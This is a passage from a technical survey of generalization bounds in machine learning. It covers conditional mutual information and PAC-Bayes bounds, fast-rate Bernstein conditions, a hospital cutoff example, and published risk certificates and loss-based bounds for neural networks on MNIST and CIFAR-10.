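excess risk − training excess ≤ 3.6η × (average of r² on a new patient) + CMI/(ηn).

The inequality for a pair contains the squared excess loss of the unused patient only. Grünwald and colleagues credit Audibert with an earlier version that contains both squares, but the square for the training record is hard to remove, because the model was fitted to that record. The unused patient is new to the model, so the Bernstein condition applies. With β = 1, the average of r² is at most B times the excess risk. Setting η = 1/(7.2B) makes the first term on the right at most half the excess risk, and moving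 it to the left gives

excess risk ≤ 2 × training excess + 14.4B × CMI/n.

The gap is therefore at most the training excess plus 14.4B × CMI/n. This is half the information term in the general formula, which must hold for every β. For smaller β, the Bernstein condition leaves an extra term that grows with η, and balancing it against CMI/(ηn) gives the exponent 1/(2 − β).

The inequality for a pair fails for unbounded losses, even sub-Gaussian ones. Grünwald and colleagues think extending their result to such losses would require fundamentally new ideas.

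### Why the ordinary information terms fail for cutoffs

The theorem uses CMI because the other information terms can be arbitrarily large for cutoffs, even though cutoffs have a VC dimension of only 1. The proofs of this are for noise-free labels, which are the easiest case.

Suppose the marker has N possible readings. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) show in *Learners that Use Little Information* that, for any learner that always outputs a cutoff with no training errors, there is a distribution of patients for which the mutual information I(W;S) is at least of order (log log N)/n².

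The argument for a deterministic learner uses training sets in which all but two patients are healthy and have the lowest possible reading. Of the remaining two, one is healthy with reading i and the other is ill with a higher reading j. The learner must put its cutoff between i and j. These cutoffs form a table with a row for each i and a column for each j.

Each time N doubles, the largest number of different cutoffs in any one row or column goes up by at least one. To see why, we split the readings into a lower and an upper half. By induction, some row has many different cutoffs in the lower half, and some column has equally many in the upper half. The cell where they cross contains one more cutoff. If this cutoff is in the lower half, it is new to the column, and otherwise it is new to the row. So some row or column contains on the order of log N different cutoffs. If it is a row, we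 fix the healthy patient's reading at that row and choose the ill patient's reading at random from columns whose cutoffs all differ. The cutoff then identifies the chosen reading, so it carries about log log N of information. The factor 1/n² is the approximate probability that a training set has this special form.

*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) removes that factor and shows that the information adds up when a learner must find several cutoffs. If the hospital needs a separate cutoff for each of d age groups, the class has VC dimension d, and any such learner must reveal information of order d log log(N/d) for some distribution.

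These lower bounds are small for realistic N. For 32-bit readings, log₂ log₂ N is 5. Bassily and colleagues also show that a learner that picks at random among the cutoffs with no training errors reveals at most about log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits, or about 6 bits here. Not every class of VC dimension 1 has this problem. If each classifier flags exactly one possible reading as ill, the same random choice reveals at most 2 bits when there are at least twice as many possible readings as training records.

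*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds fail even for learners that make a few training errors or return something other than a cutoff. For any learner, any n and any number K, there is a noise-free distribution of patients for which the following holds under every prior. With probability at least 1/16 over the training set, either the KL divergence exceeds K or the population loss exceeds 25%. This is true even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. The fast-rate PAC-Bayes bounds contain the same KL divergence, so they fail too.

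The proof uses Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any sufficiently large structure. For any learner, there is a large set of readings on which its behavior depends almost entirely on the order of the readings and not on their values. If patients are drawn evenly from this set and the correct cutoff is in the middle, an accurate posterior must switch from "healthy" to "ill" fairly abruptly at one of the training readings. That reading could be almost anywhere in a huge set, and no single prior can give enough probability to every possible position.

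The bad distribution has to depend on the learner. If the learner already knows how readings are distributed (though not which patients are ill), it can consider only about 1/ε cutoffs, spaced so that one is always within ε of the correct one. A uniform prior over these cutoffs keeps the KL divergence below about log(1/ε). Bassily and colleagues show that in this setting, information of order d log n is enough for any class of VC dimension d.

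The result of Livni and Moran has little direct practical effect for a single cutoff. It matters more as a limit on what PAC-Bayes can explain in principle. It implies that the number of records needed for a useful PAC-Bayes guarantee grows at least like log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to bring it down to 1. With base-2 logarithms, log* N is at most 5 for every N up to 2^65,536.

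*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends this limit beyond cutoffs. If a class has a learner whose KL divergence stays bounded, even with a different prior for each distribution, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. That dimension is finite only if the lists of cutoffs the class can reproduce have a maximum length. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that linear classifiers and even neural networks contain cutoffs as special cases, so the negative results for mutual information also apply to them.

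### Counting cutoffs in a supersample

Conditioning on the supersample replaces the N possible readings with the 2n that occur in it. The hospital's learner always puts its cutoff at one of these readings or below all of them, so at most 2n + 1 cutoffs are possible. A uniform prior over these cutoffs is allowed because it doesn't use the coin flips, and it gives a KL divergence of log(2n + 1) for any N, even when the learner is deterministic.

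By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n patients in at most about (2n)^d ways. This gives an information term of about d log(2n), provided that each labeling corresponds to at most one output. The earlier learner that encoded its training set in the spare digits of its cutoff violates this condition. Steinke and Zakynthinou prevent this by fixing an order on the class in advance and returning the first model with the fewest training errors. The hospital's rule of taking the lowest cutoff does the same.

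For d = 1 and n = 10,000, the information term is at most 9.9 nats. Leaving out constants, the slow order √(information/n) is 3.1 percentage points and the fast order is 0.10 points. If labels are least reliable near the cutoff, so that β = ½, the order is 1.0 points. With constants, the bounds for 10% label noise are:

| Bound on the gap | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root CMI bound | 4.5 points | 0.54 points |
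| Binary KL bound | 2.8 points | 0.32 points |
| Excess-risk bound, 14.4B × information/n | 1.8 points | 0.026 points |
| True gap | 0.014 points | 0.00014 points |

The excess-risk bound is the only one of the three that shrinks at nearly the right rate, but it is more than 100 times too large at n = 10,000. Part of the gap comes from the constant 14.4B = 18, and the rest from counting all 2n + 1 cutoffs equally, even though the learner nearly always picks one of a handful near the correct position. The true CMI is probably no more than a few nats, as it is without noise.

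Noisier labels increase the constant B. If 49% of labels are wrong, B is 50, and the excess-risk bound is looser than the square-root bound until the hospital has about four million records. With 10% noise, the excess-risk bound becomes tighter at about 1,300 records.

### One inequality for averages and single training sets

Grünwald and colleagues state their main theorem as an exponential stochastic inequality, or ESI. For two random quantities X and Y and a number η > 0, the ESI says that

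average of e^(η(X − Y)) ≤ 1.

This implies that X is at most Y on average, because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential. Also, by Markov's inequality, e^(η(X − Y)) exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so X ≤ Y + log(1/δ)/η with probability at least 1 − δ. This second bound is tighter when η is larger.

In the theorem, X is the gap on one training set. Y contains the training excess, the information term and a remainder of 6η/n, where η can be at most of order √n. In the bound on the average gap, η can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the remainder disappears. The high-probability bound adds a term log(1/δ)/η, which shrinks as η grows. Because η is limited to order √n, this term and the remainder still add up to order 1/√n.

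A term of this order is unavoidable, because even if the hospital always used the best cutoff and learned nothing from its records, the training loss would vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points at n = 10,000. The new bound improves on earlier PAC-Bayes bounds because this term no longer multiplies the information. If the information grows like √n, the usual square-root bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the new one shrinks like n^(−1/2) when β = 1.

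However, the published constants are far from practical. With 10% label noise, 95% confidence and 10,000 records, the remainder alone is about 6.5, even though no gap can exceed 1. The remainder falls below 0.01 only after four billion records.

High-probability bounds on the excess risk don't need this remainder, because the best model's fluctuations cancel. For β = 1, an intermediate step in the proof implies that a learner minimizing the training loss has an excess risk of at most 14.4B × (information + log(1/δ))/n. For the hospital, this bound is 2.3 points at 95% confidence.

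### When the condition holds, and whether the hospital can tell

In classification, β = 1 whenever the class contains the best possible classifier and the chance of a wrong label never exceeds some fixed p below one half. Grünwald and colleagues say that the condition holds automatically for squared loss, with β = 1 and B = 4, when predictions and outcomes lie between −½ and ½. They say it also holds automatically with β = 1 for bounded logistic loss and other bounded losses with enough curvature, but they don't give a specific B. This is because when two predictions differ by a small amount, the squared difference between their losses is of the order of that amount squared, and curvature makes the excess risk at least of the same order.

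This also depends on the class of predictors. Suppose the outcome is ½ or −½ with equal probability, and the class contains only the predictions ¼ and −¼. Both have the same average squared loss, but their losses always differ by ½, so the condition fails for every β above 0. The usual remedy is to require a convex class, which contains every weighted average of its predictors. Here that would add the prediction 0, which has a lower average loss than either.

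With squared loss, a convex class and a learner that minimizes the training loss, every constant in the bound is known and the training excess can't be positive, so the bound depends only on n and an upper limit on the information. The hospital's classifier is harder to bound because the bound needs B, which depends on the noise rate. The training error alone doesn't reveal that rate, since an error of 10% could mean that a tenth of the labels are wrong or that no cutoff separates ill patients from healthy ones. If the hospital assumes a β that is too large or a B that is too small, its guarantee may be false. It can always assume β = 0, but that gives only the slow rate.

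The training excess is a smaller obstacle. It depends on the training loss of the unknown best model, but that loss is at least the smallest training loss in the class, which the hospital can find when its models are cutoffs. Finding that minimum is much harder for large neural networks. Grünwald and colleagues also give a version of the bound for the Gibbs algorithm that replaces the algorithm's training excess with the minimizer's.

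In 2019, Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj published a bound that requires neither β nor the best model. It replaces the best model with one trained on part of the data, and includes a variance-like term, measured from the data, that shrinks at the right rate whenever a Bernstein condition holds. But its prior can't depend on a supersample, so the impossibility results for cutoffs still apply. In 2021, Grünwald and colleagues thought it likely that their own bound could also be made computable from data, but left the question open.

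## Image classifiers judged by the information in their weights

A neural network is a classifier with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) sets them in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a small batch of training examples. SGD produces one exact set of weights, so the KL divergence to a continuous prior is infinite, as it was for an exact cutoff. To get a finite bound, researchers add random noise to the trained weights and bound the average loss of the noisy networks instead.

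The noise is usually Gaussian. Suppose the posterior is centered on the trained weights, the prior is centered on some reference weights, and both have standard deviation σ on every weight. Then

KL = (distance between the two centers)² / (2σ²).

More noise lowers the KL divergence but also makes the network misclassify more images. The other way to lower the divergence is to center the prior close to the trained weights.

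### The first useful bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centered the prior on the random initial weights. After training, they adjusted the posterior's center and the noise on each weight to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound.

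The bounds on the noisy networks' error rates were between 0.161 and 0.223, while the error rates on test images were about 0.034. For the network with the best bound, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or 0.094 nats per image. Dziugaite and Roy used the binary KL bound. The square-root form would have given 0.245 instead of 0.161, so the faster rate helped considerably. But even with no training errors, the binary KL bound would have been 0.09, so most of the remaining looseness came from the KL divergence.

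### Priors trained on part of the data

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, train the prior on one part of the training set and compute the bound on the rest. The posterior still uses all the data, but n in the bound is smaller because it excludes the images used to train the prior.

A prior that depends on some of the training data can give a tighter bound than even the best prior that ignores the data, which is the average posterior. In one example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples in steps of decreasing size. Every data-free prior gives a vacuous bound, but a prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15. The early examples cause the largest steps, so they largely determine the final weights.

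On MNIST, with posteriors centered on the weights that SGD found, their best bound was about 0.11. The best previously published figure was 0.46.

If spare images are available, testing the network on them is simpler and gives a tighter guarantee than a bound. Dziugaite and colleagues reply that a bound might help explain why the network generalizes, which a test can't do. By that standard, the divergence between posterior and prior should account for a substantial part of what the network learned.

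### Slow and fast bounds on the same networks

Hellström and Durisi made the most direct comparison of the two rates. They trained two networks, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,080 weights, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers and 837,610 weights, each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. The 60,000 available images formed the supersample, so each network trained on n = 30,000 of them.

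The ideal prior is the average posterior over all 2ⁿ possible selections of training images, which is infeasible to compute. Hellström and Durisi approximated it by training a network on each of ten overlapping subsets of the supersample, from the same starting weights, and averaging the ten sets of final weights. This prior may depend on every image because it doesn't depend on the selection bits. They then made the noise as large as they could without changing the training accuracy by more than a fixed threshold, usually 5 percentage points on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST.

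The best bounds were 0.15 for LeNet-5 on MNIST, 0.19 for the fully connected network on MNIST, and 0.35 for LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST. Hellström and Durisi give the comparable figures from Dziugaite and colleagues as about 0.13, 0.18 and 0.36. With either formula, a bound of 0.15 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.05 nats per image, or 1,500 nats in total across all 431,080 weights. The bounds for a single network with noise added once were numerically indistinguishable from those for the average noisy network.

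The fast-rate bound tended to be tighter on MNIST, and the square-root bound was tighter on Fashion-MNIST. The constants explain this. The fast-rate bound was 1.795 × training loss + 2.98 × information per image, and the square-root bound was approximately training loss + √(2 × information per image). If the information is 0.02 nats per image, the fast-rate bound is 0.15 and the square-root bound is 0.25 at a training loss of 0.05, but they are 0.42 and 0.40 at a training loss of 0.20. The fast-rate bound is never tighter if the training loss is above 0.21 or the information is above 0.23 nats per image. Fashion-MNIST is harder to learn, which raises both the training loss and the information.

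With longer training, both bounds tightened at first, then loosened as the noiseless network's training error fell to around 0.001. Dziugaite and colleagues had found the same pattern and suggested that the extra optimization moves the weights in ways the prior can't predict. When Hellström and Durisi allowed more noise by raising the MNIST threshold from 5 to 15 points, the bounds improved, but the noisy network's actual test error went up.

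### Random labels

Zhang and others showed in 2017 that SGD can train large networks to almost zero error even when the labels are random. Such a network can't predict new labels, so a non-vacuous bound has to depend on something that differs between training on real labels and training on random ones.

The KL divergence does differ. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, it rose to 201,131 nats, and the bound was 1.35. Hellström and Durisi replaced varying proportions of the labels in the two-class version of MNIST. The last column below follows from either of their bounds:

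| Random labels | Test loss | Square-root bound | Fast-rate bound | Information per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.216 | 5.56 | 44.5 | 14.9 nats |
| 50% | 0.364 | 9.81 | 141.0 | 47.3 nats |
| 75% | 0.461 | 10.45 | 160.1 | 53.7 nats |
| 100% | 0.494 | 11.67 | 200.4 | 67.2 nats |

Both bounds are vacuous throughout, though they rise with the test loss. The square-root bound is consistently about 25 times too large. The fast-rate bound is much larger because it has no square root to reduce values above 1.

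Most of this excess comes from the approximate prior. With the ideal prior, the KL divergence could not exceed one selection bit, or 0.69 nats, per image. The figures in the table are 21 to 97 times that limit. Even the ideal prior should give a vacuous bound when all the labels are random. It might give a nonvacuous bound when only 25% are random, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

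### Information that grows with the training set

To see how the bounds depend on the number of training images, n, Hellström and Durisi varied n and always stopped training at the same loss. Both bounds shrank as n grew, but at similar rates. If the information had stayed fixed, ten times as many images would have cut the information term by 90% in the fast-rate bound and 68% in the square-root bound. If the information had grown like n^0.9, the cuts would have been only 21% and 11%. They concluded that the growth was almost linear, so the fast-rate formula offered little advantage. For small training sets both bounds were vacuous, even though the networks generalized almost perfectly.

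Since the KL divergence grows almost linearly with n, its formula implies that the distance between the two centers, measured in units of the noise, grows almost like √n. By contrast, averages of normal readings from different training sets get closer together as n increases. However, the experiment measured the divergence from a particular Gaussian prior, and the CMI itself may grow more slowly.

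### Adding up information over training steps

Another approach puts noise into the training itself. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step. In 2018, Pensia and others bounded the information in its final weights by adding up what each step reveals, an argument that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues set out:

I(final weights; S) ≤ sum over steps t of I(Wₜ; S | Wₜ₋₁).

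Each term is conditioned on the previous weights, so it counts only the information the new step adds. If the gradient moves the weights by a distance of at most a, and the noise has standard deviation s on each weight, the step adds at most a²/(2s²) nats. With a = s, 10,000 steps add at most 5,000 nats, and the square-root bound for 60,000 images is 0.20. But in a network the size of LeNet-5, this much noise would typically move the weights about 650 times as far as the gradient does.

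The sum also grows with training time. If the batch size and the number of passes through the data are fixed, the number of steps is proportional to n. Unless each step adds less to the sum as n grows, the bound on the information is also proportional to n, and neither the square-root nor the fast-rate generalization bound shrinks.

Later work reduces the amount each step adds to the bound. A gradient reveals information about the training set only through the part that couldn't be predicted without the full set, so *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) builds its prior from random subsets of the training data. The bound can also use the variance of the gradients instead of their length, and *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) points out that experimenters can estimate this variance at each step.

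Ordinary SGD has no added noise, so these arguments don't apply to it directly. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) models the randomness from the choice of batches as Gaussian noise and adds up the steps as before. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) adds noise only in the analysis. Gradient size may also be a rough indicator. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a bound from average gradient norms for models that generate data by removing noise.

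*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) describes a bound by Harel and others that doesn't grow with training time. It covers noisy training whose long-run distribution is that of the Gibbs algorithm, which weights each model by e^(−β × training loss). The KL divergence to this long-run distribution never increases during training, so if training starts from a random draw from the prior, the KL divergence to the prior is always at most β times the average training loss of such a draw. For losses between 0 and 1 this is at most β, so a fast-rate bound has an information term of order β/n.

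The bound is the same for random labels, though, and it becomes vacuous once β exceeds n. Maurer and colleagues replace it with an exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm:

KL = area between the curve of average training loss, as β rises from zero to its final value, and the final training loss.

With real labels, the loss falls quickly while β is still small, so the area under the loss curve is small. On 8,000 MNIST images in two classes, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.10 at β = 1,000. With random labels, the loss falls much more slowly, so the area is larger even if the final training loss is also close to zero. The resulting bound can distinguish real labels from random ones at large β.

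### The best certificates

Researchers call a computed guarantee of this kind a risk certificate. The tightest ones come from networks trained to minimize the bound itself. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports a certificate of 0.0155 and a test error of 0.0104 for a convolutional network on MNIST, with a prior trained on half of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certificate of 0.1667 and a test error of 0.1475.

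These certificates explain little about generalization. The center of the CIFAR-10 prior already had a test error of 0.149, and the KL divergence was only 0.0003 nats per image. Almost all the learning happened while the prior was being trained, and the remaining images served mainly as a test set. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) make the same objection in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* and use only priors that do not depend on the data.

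The certificates are much weaker when the prior does not use data. The best bound García-Pérez and colleagues report on MNIST is 0.315, about the same as the 2020 figure for a similar network. On CIFAR-10 their best is 0.738, from a network with 9,946 weights, where random guessing has an error rate of 0.9. A network with 315,722 weights gave 0.758, and networks with nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but this is true only for data-free priors, because Dziugaite and colleagues had reached about 0.23 in 2020 by training on the bound with a data-dependent prior.

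Maurer and colleagues report lower figures on MNIST with a data-free prior: 0.247 for a fully connected network and 0.2025 for a convolutional one. However, SGLD only approximates the Gibbs algorithm, and rigorously correcting for the difference would require impractically small steps of about 10⁻⁷. They instead train the same network on random labels, rescale the area until the bound matches the known error rate for those labels, and apply the same factor to the real labels. In their two-class experiments the factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, so rescaling lowered the bounds. The rescaled bounds held in every case they tried, but they are estimates rather than guarantees because there is no proof that one factor fits both kinds of label.

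| Work | Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Data-free | 0.161 (two classes) | – |
| *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* | Data-free | 0.2165 | – |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | Data-free | 0.315 | 0.738 |
| Maurer and colleagues | Data-free, calibrated | 0.2025 | – |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Trained on part of the data | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Hellström and Durisi | Trained on the supersample | 0.15 | – |
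| *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* | Trained on part of the data | 0.0155 | 0.1667 |

The bounds are loose partly because different weights can produce exactly the same classifier. In many networks, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the KL divergence. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling that gives the smallest divergence. This typically reduces the divergence by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which makes some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Their bound is of the square-root type, so a fourfold reduction in the divergence can only halve its information part.

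## Image classifiers judged by the information in their losses

In *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) base their bounds on the information in a network's predictions on the supersample, rather than the information in its weights.

Their approach helps most when training is deterministic, as when SGD runs with a fixed random seed. Each selection of training images then almost always produces different weights, so the weights reveal all n selection bits, and the square-root CMI bound is 1.18 whether or not the network generalizes. Weights can also store information that has no effect on predictions. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention membership attacks, which test whether a particular example was in the training set. These attacks work better with access to the weights than with predictions alone.

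The tightest of their bounds considers one pair at a time:

|gap| ≤ average over supersamples and pairs of √(2 × information in the pair's two predictions about its selection bit).

The other n − 1 selection bits act as noise, so this information can be small even when training is deterministic. It is also fairly easy to estimate, because with two classes the predictions on a pair have four possible combinations and the bit has two values, so eight frequencies are enough. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the bound closely followed the gap, even for a network with 3 million weights trained on only 4,000 examples, where the gap was 1%.

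### From predictions to loss differences

Later papers replaced the predictions with simpler quantities. In 2022, Hellström and Durisi used each pair's two losses, extending the evaluated CMI that Steinke and Zakynthinou had introduced. In 2023, Wang and Mao used the difference between the two losses.

These steps can't increase the information, because of the data-processing inequality. If someone computes B from A without any other knowledge of U, then B reveals no more about U than A does. Once the supersample is known, the weights determine the predictions, the predictions determine the losses, and the losses determine their difference. Given the supersample, therefore,

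I(loss difference; Uᵢ) ≤ I(loss pair; Uᵢ) ≤ I(predictions; Uᵢ) ≤ I(W; Uᵢ).

The information lost at each step does not affect the gap. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog as a cat if it trained on that photograph and as a truck otherwise. The prediction determines the selection bit, but the loss is 1 either way. Or suppose the network classifies both images in a pair correctly if it trained on the first, and both incorrectly if it trained on the second. The two losses determine the bit, but their difference is always zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the gap.

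With ten classes, a pair of predictions has 100 possible values, a pair of 0-or-1 losses has four, and the difference between the two losses has three. With two classes, the losses and labels together determine the predictions, so replacing predictions with losses doesn't reduce the information once the labels are known.

A weighted fast-rate bound needs more than the loss difference, which is 0 both when the network gets both images in a pair right and when it gets both wrong. Only the second case affects the weighted gap. Hellström and Durisi's linear and binary KL bounds therefore use the loss pair, and Wang and Mao's weighted bound uses the loss of one image from each pair. A single loss is also a function of the loss pair, so it can't carry more information than the loss pair does.

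### An exact formula for error rates

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the single-loss information and the training error together determine the population error exactly.

Consider one image from a pair. If the network trained on it, the network misclassifies it with probability p, the average training error. Otherwise it does so with probability q, the average population error. The information that the loss carries about the selection bit is therefore

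I = h((p + q)/2) − ½h(p) − ½h(q),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coins. For a fixed p, it rises steadily as q increases from p to 1, so each value of the information corresponds to exactly one population error. The result assumes that the population error is at least as high as the training error and that the algorithm treats all training examples alike.

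For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues first round each loss randomly to 0 or 1. A loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The rounding leaves the average losses unchanged and makes the formula exact again. It also fixes a failure of loss-based bounds in convex optimization, the subject of the next section.

### What the square root leaves out

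Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, show why bounds of the form √information are loose when errors are rare. Let G be the unused image's loss minus the training image's loss. In the comparison run, the selection bit is independent of the network, so G averages zero and 1 + tG averages 1, for any t. Choosing F = log(1 + tG) in the Donsker–Varadhan formula therefore makes the fluctuation term exactly zero, and what remains is

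I(loss difference; Uᵢ) ≥ average of log(1 + tG).

Replacing the logarithm with a quadratic that lies below it, and choosing the best t, gives

gap² ≤ 2 × (v + |gap|) × I(loss difference; Uᵢ),

where v is the average squared loss difference and the gap is the one for that pair. Wang and Mao call this an "oracle" bound because the gap appears on both sides, but solving for the gap gives I + √(I² + 2vI). The ordinary square-root bound in effect replaces v + |gap| with a constant, even though both terms may shrink as n grows.

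The same proof works with other divergences in place of KL. Squared Hellinger information, which compares the square roots of probabilities instead of their logarithms, gave the best results in the experiments.

The table below applies the main bounds to two hypothetical networks. It assumes that all pairs are alike, that the observer doesn't see the supersample, and that the less accurate network's errors on the two images in a pair are independent. All bounds are on the gap and are given in percentage points.

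| Bound | Training error 0%, population error 1% | Training error 20%, population error 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root, loss difference | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Oracle bound, solved for the gap | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Binary KL, loss pair | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Weighted, single loss, best γ | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon, single loss | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| True gap | 1.0 | 5.0 |

For the accurate network, the square-root bound is much better if the observer sees the supersample and the square root comes before averaging. Suppose 1% of images are so unusual that the network misclassifies them unless it trained on them, and it classifies all others correctly. Then only about 2% of pairs carry any information, and the bound is 2.3 points instead of 11.8.

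### The shared experiments

Most of these papers use the same image experiments, which Harutyunyan and colleagues designed. Wang and Mao added artificial data, for which they could draw as many supersamples as they liked.

| Model and data | Training examples | Runs at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network, MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 | 5 supersamples × 30 selections |
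| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 | 2 supersamples × 40 selections |
| Four-layer convolutional network with SGLD, MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 4,000 | 5 supersamples × 30 selections |
| Linear classifier, artificial Gaussian data | roughly 10 to 200 | 50 supersamples × 100 selections |

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The experimenters fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data. They trained the MNIST network from scratch for 200 passes with Adam, a variant of SGD. They ran SGLD for 40 passes.

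The experimenters estimate the information with a plug-in estimator, which puts the observed frequency of each combination of losses and selection bit into the formula for mutual information. This tends to overestimate small amounts of information, because chance differences between frequencies look like dependence and the estimate can never be negative. Suppose one image in a pair has a loss that varies between runs but is unrelated to the selection bit. The square-root term for that pair should be zero, but with 30 runs its estimate averages about 15 percentage points. The overestimate in the final bound is much smaller, because the bound averages over all pairs and most pairs in an accurate network have the same losses in every run.

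On MNIST, every network that Hellström and Durisi trained on up to 1,000 images reached zero training error, and the zero-error bound was the tightest for these networks. At 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so the zero-error bound no longer applied. The binary KL bound was well below the square-root bound at every training-set size on MNIST, and also on CIFAR-10.

Wang and Mao's variance and sharpness bounds were even lower on both datasets, with curves too close together to distinguish. Their formula without γ was slightly looser than the binary KL bound. When Dong and colleagues reran the experiments in 2025, the Jensen–Shannon bound matched the measured gap, as expected. Wang and Mao's fast-rate bound was only slightly above the gap for error rates, but clearly above it for cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability.

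For SGLD, the loss-based bounds can also be compared with a weight-based bound from 2019 work that builds its prior from random subsets of the data. On MNIST, the weight-based bound was lower than the loss-based ones early in training, but Wang and Mao's sharpness bound became lower at about the fifth pass through the data. Weight-based bounds tend to grow as training continues, while loss-based bounds remain stable. On CIFAR-10, the binary KL bound was lower than the weight-based bound from the start.

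The two approaches differ more clearly when labels are random. Hellström and Durisi randomized the labels of half or all of the MNIST images, and the networks still reached zero or nearly zero training error. The loss-based bounds gave reasonable estimates of the test error throughout, whereas their weight-based bounds in similar experiments had been above 5 even with a quarter of the labels random. The loss-based bounds also showed which learning rate, width and depth gave the lowest and highest test errors, though these choices made little difference with 4,000 training images.

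### When the training loss is large

With artificial data, Wang and Mao could control how much the classes overlapped. When a linear classifier could separate the classes, the fast-rate bounds were tighter than the square-root bounds, and with two classes the variance bound nearly equaled the true error. The variance bound was the lowest except with ten classes and ten training examples, where the binary KL bound was lower.

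The order of the bounds changed when the classes overlapped. With two classes, the square-root bounds were tighter than the binary KL bound, and the variance bound was only slightly tighter than the square-root bound for loss differences. With ten classes, the binary KL bound was always vacuous. Only the square-root bound that uses loss differences without the supersample stayed below 1 at every sample size, though the sharpness bound was competitive with more than 50 examples.

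A large training loss doesn't explain this by itself, because in the earlier table the binary KL bound is still smaller than the square-root bound at a training error of 20% (7.0 points against 8.5). The two bounds in the experiment also used different information terms. Hellström and Durisi's binary KL bound conditions on the supersample, which can only increase the information, while the best square-root bound doesn't condition on it.

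The estimator probably contributed too. Wang and Mao had 100 runs per supersample to estimate the conditional information, but could pool all 5,000 runs for the unconditional version. If all four combinations of losses occur in a pair but don't depend on the selection bit, the true information is zero, yet estimates from 100 runs average about 0.015 nats. At 20% training error, this bias alone would put the binary KL bound about 15 percentage points above the training error. Overlapping classes produce many more such pairs than separable ones.

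### Bounds for one trained network

The bounds so far in this section limit the average gap. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Information-Theoretic Generalization*, bound the gap for a single training run, and their loss doesn't need a fixed maximum. They replace the information about the selection bits with the entropy of the losses, which measures how unpredictable the losses are. With probability at least 1 − δ,

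unused loss − training loss ≤ √( 2v × (H + log(1/δ)/λ + log(2/δ)) / n ).

Here v is the average squared loss difference in that run, and λ is any number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1 − λ of the whole list of loss differences. For small λ, H is slightly larger than the Shannon entropy.

The entropy is never smaller than the information it replaces, but v can offset this. For a network with no training errors and a 1% error rate on 4,000 unused images, the bound is about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, if the loss differences are independent across pairs. But H is then proportional to n, so the bound doesn't keep shrinking as n grows unless the errors become rarer.

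Dong and colleagues also adapt fast-rate bounds to cross-entropy. After training, most images have losses near zero and a few have very large ones. A single weight on the training loss has to be high enough for the largest loss, so they give each image its own weight. They also split each loss at a threshold and apply a fast-rate bound to the part below it and a square-root bound to the part above it. The combined bound was much tighter than either bound alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was also tighter than the high-probability binary KL bound, which scales with the largest possible loss.

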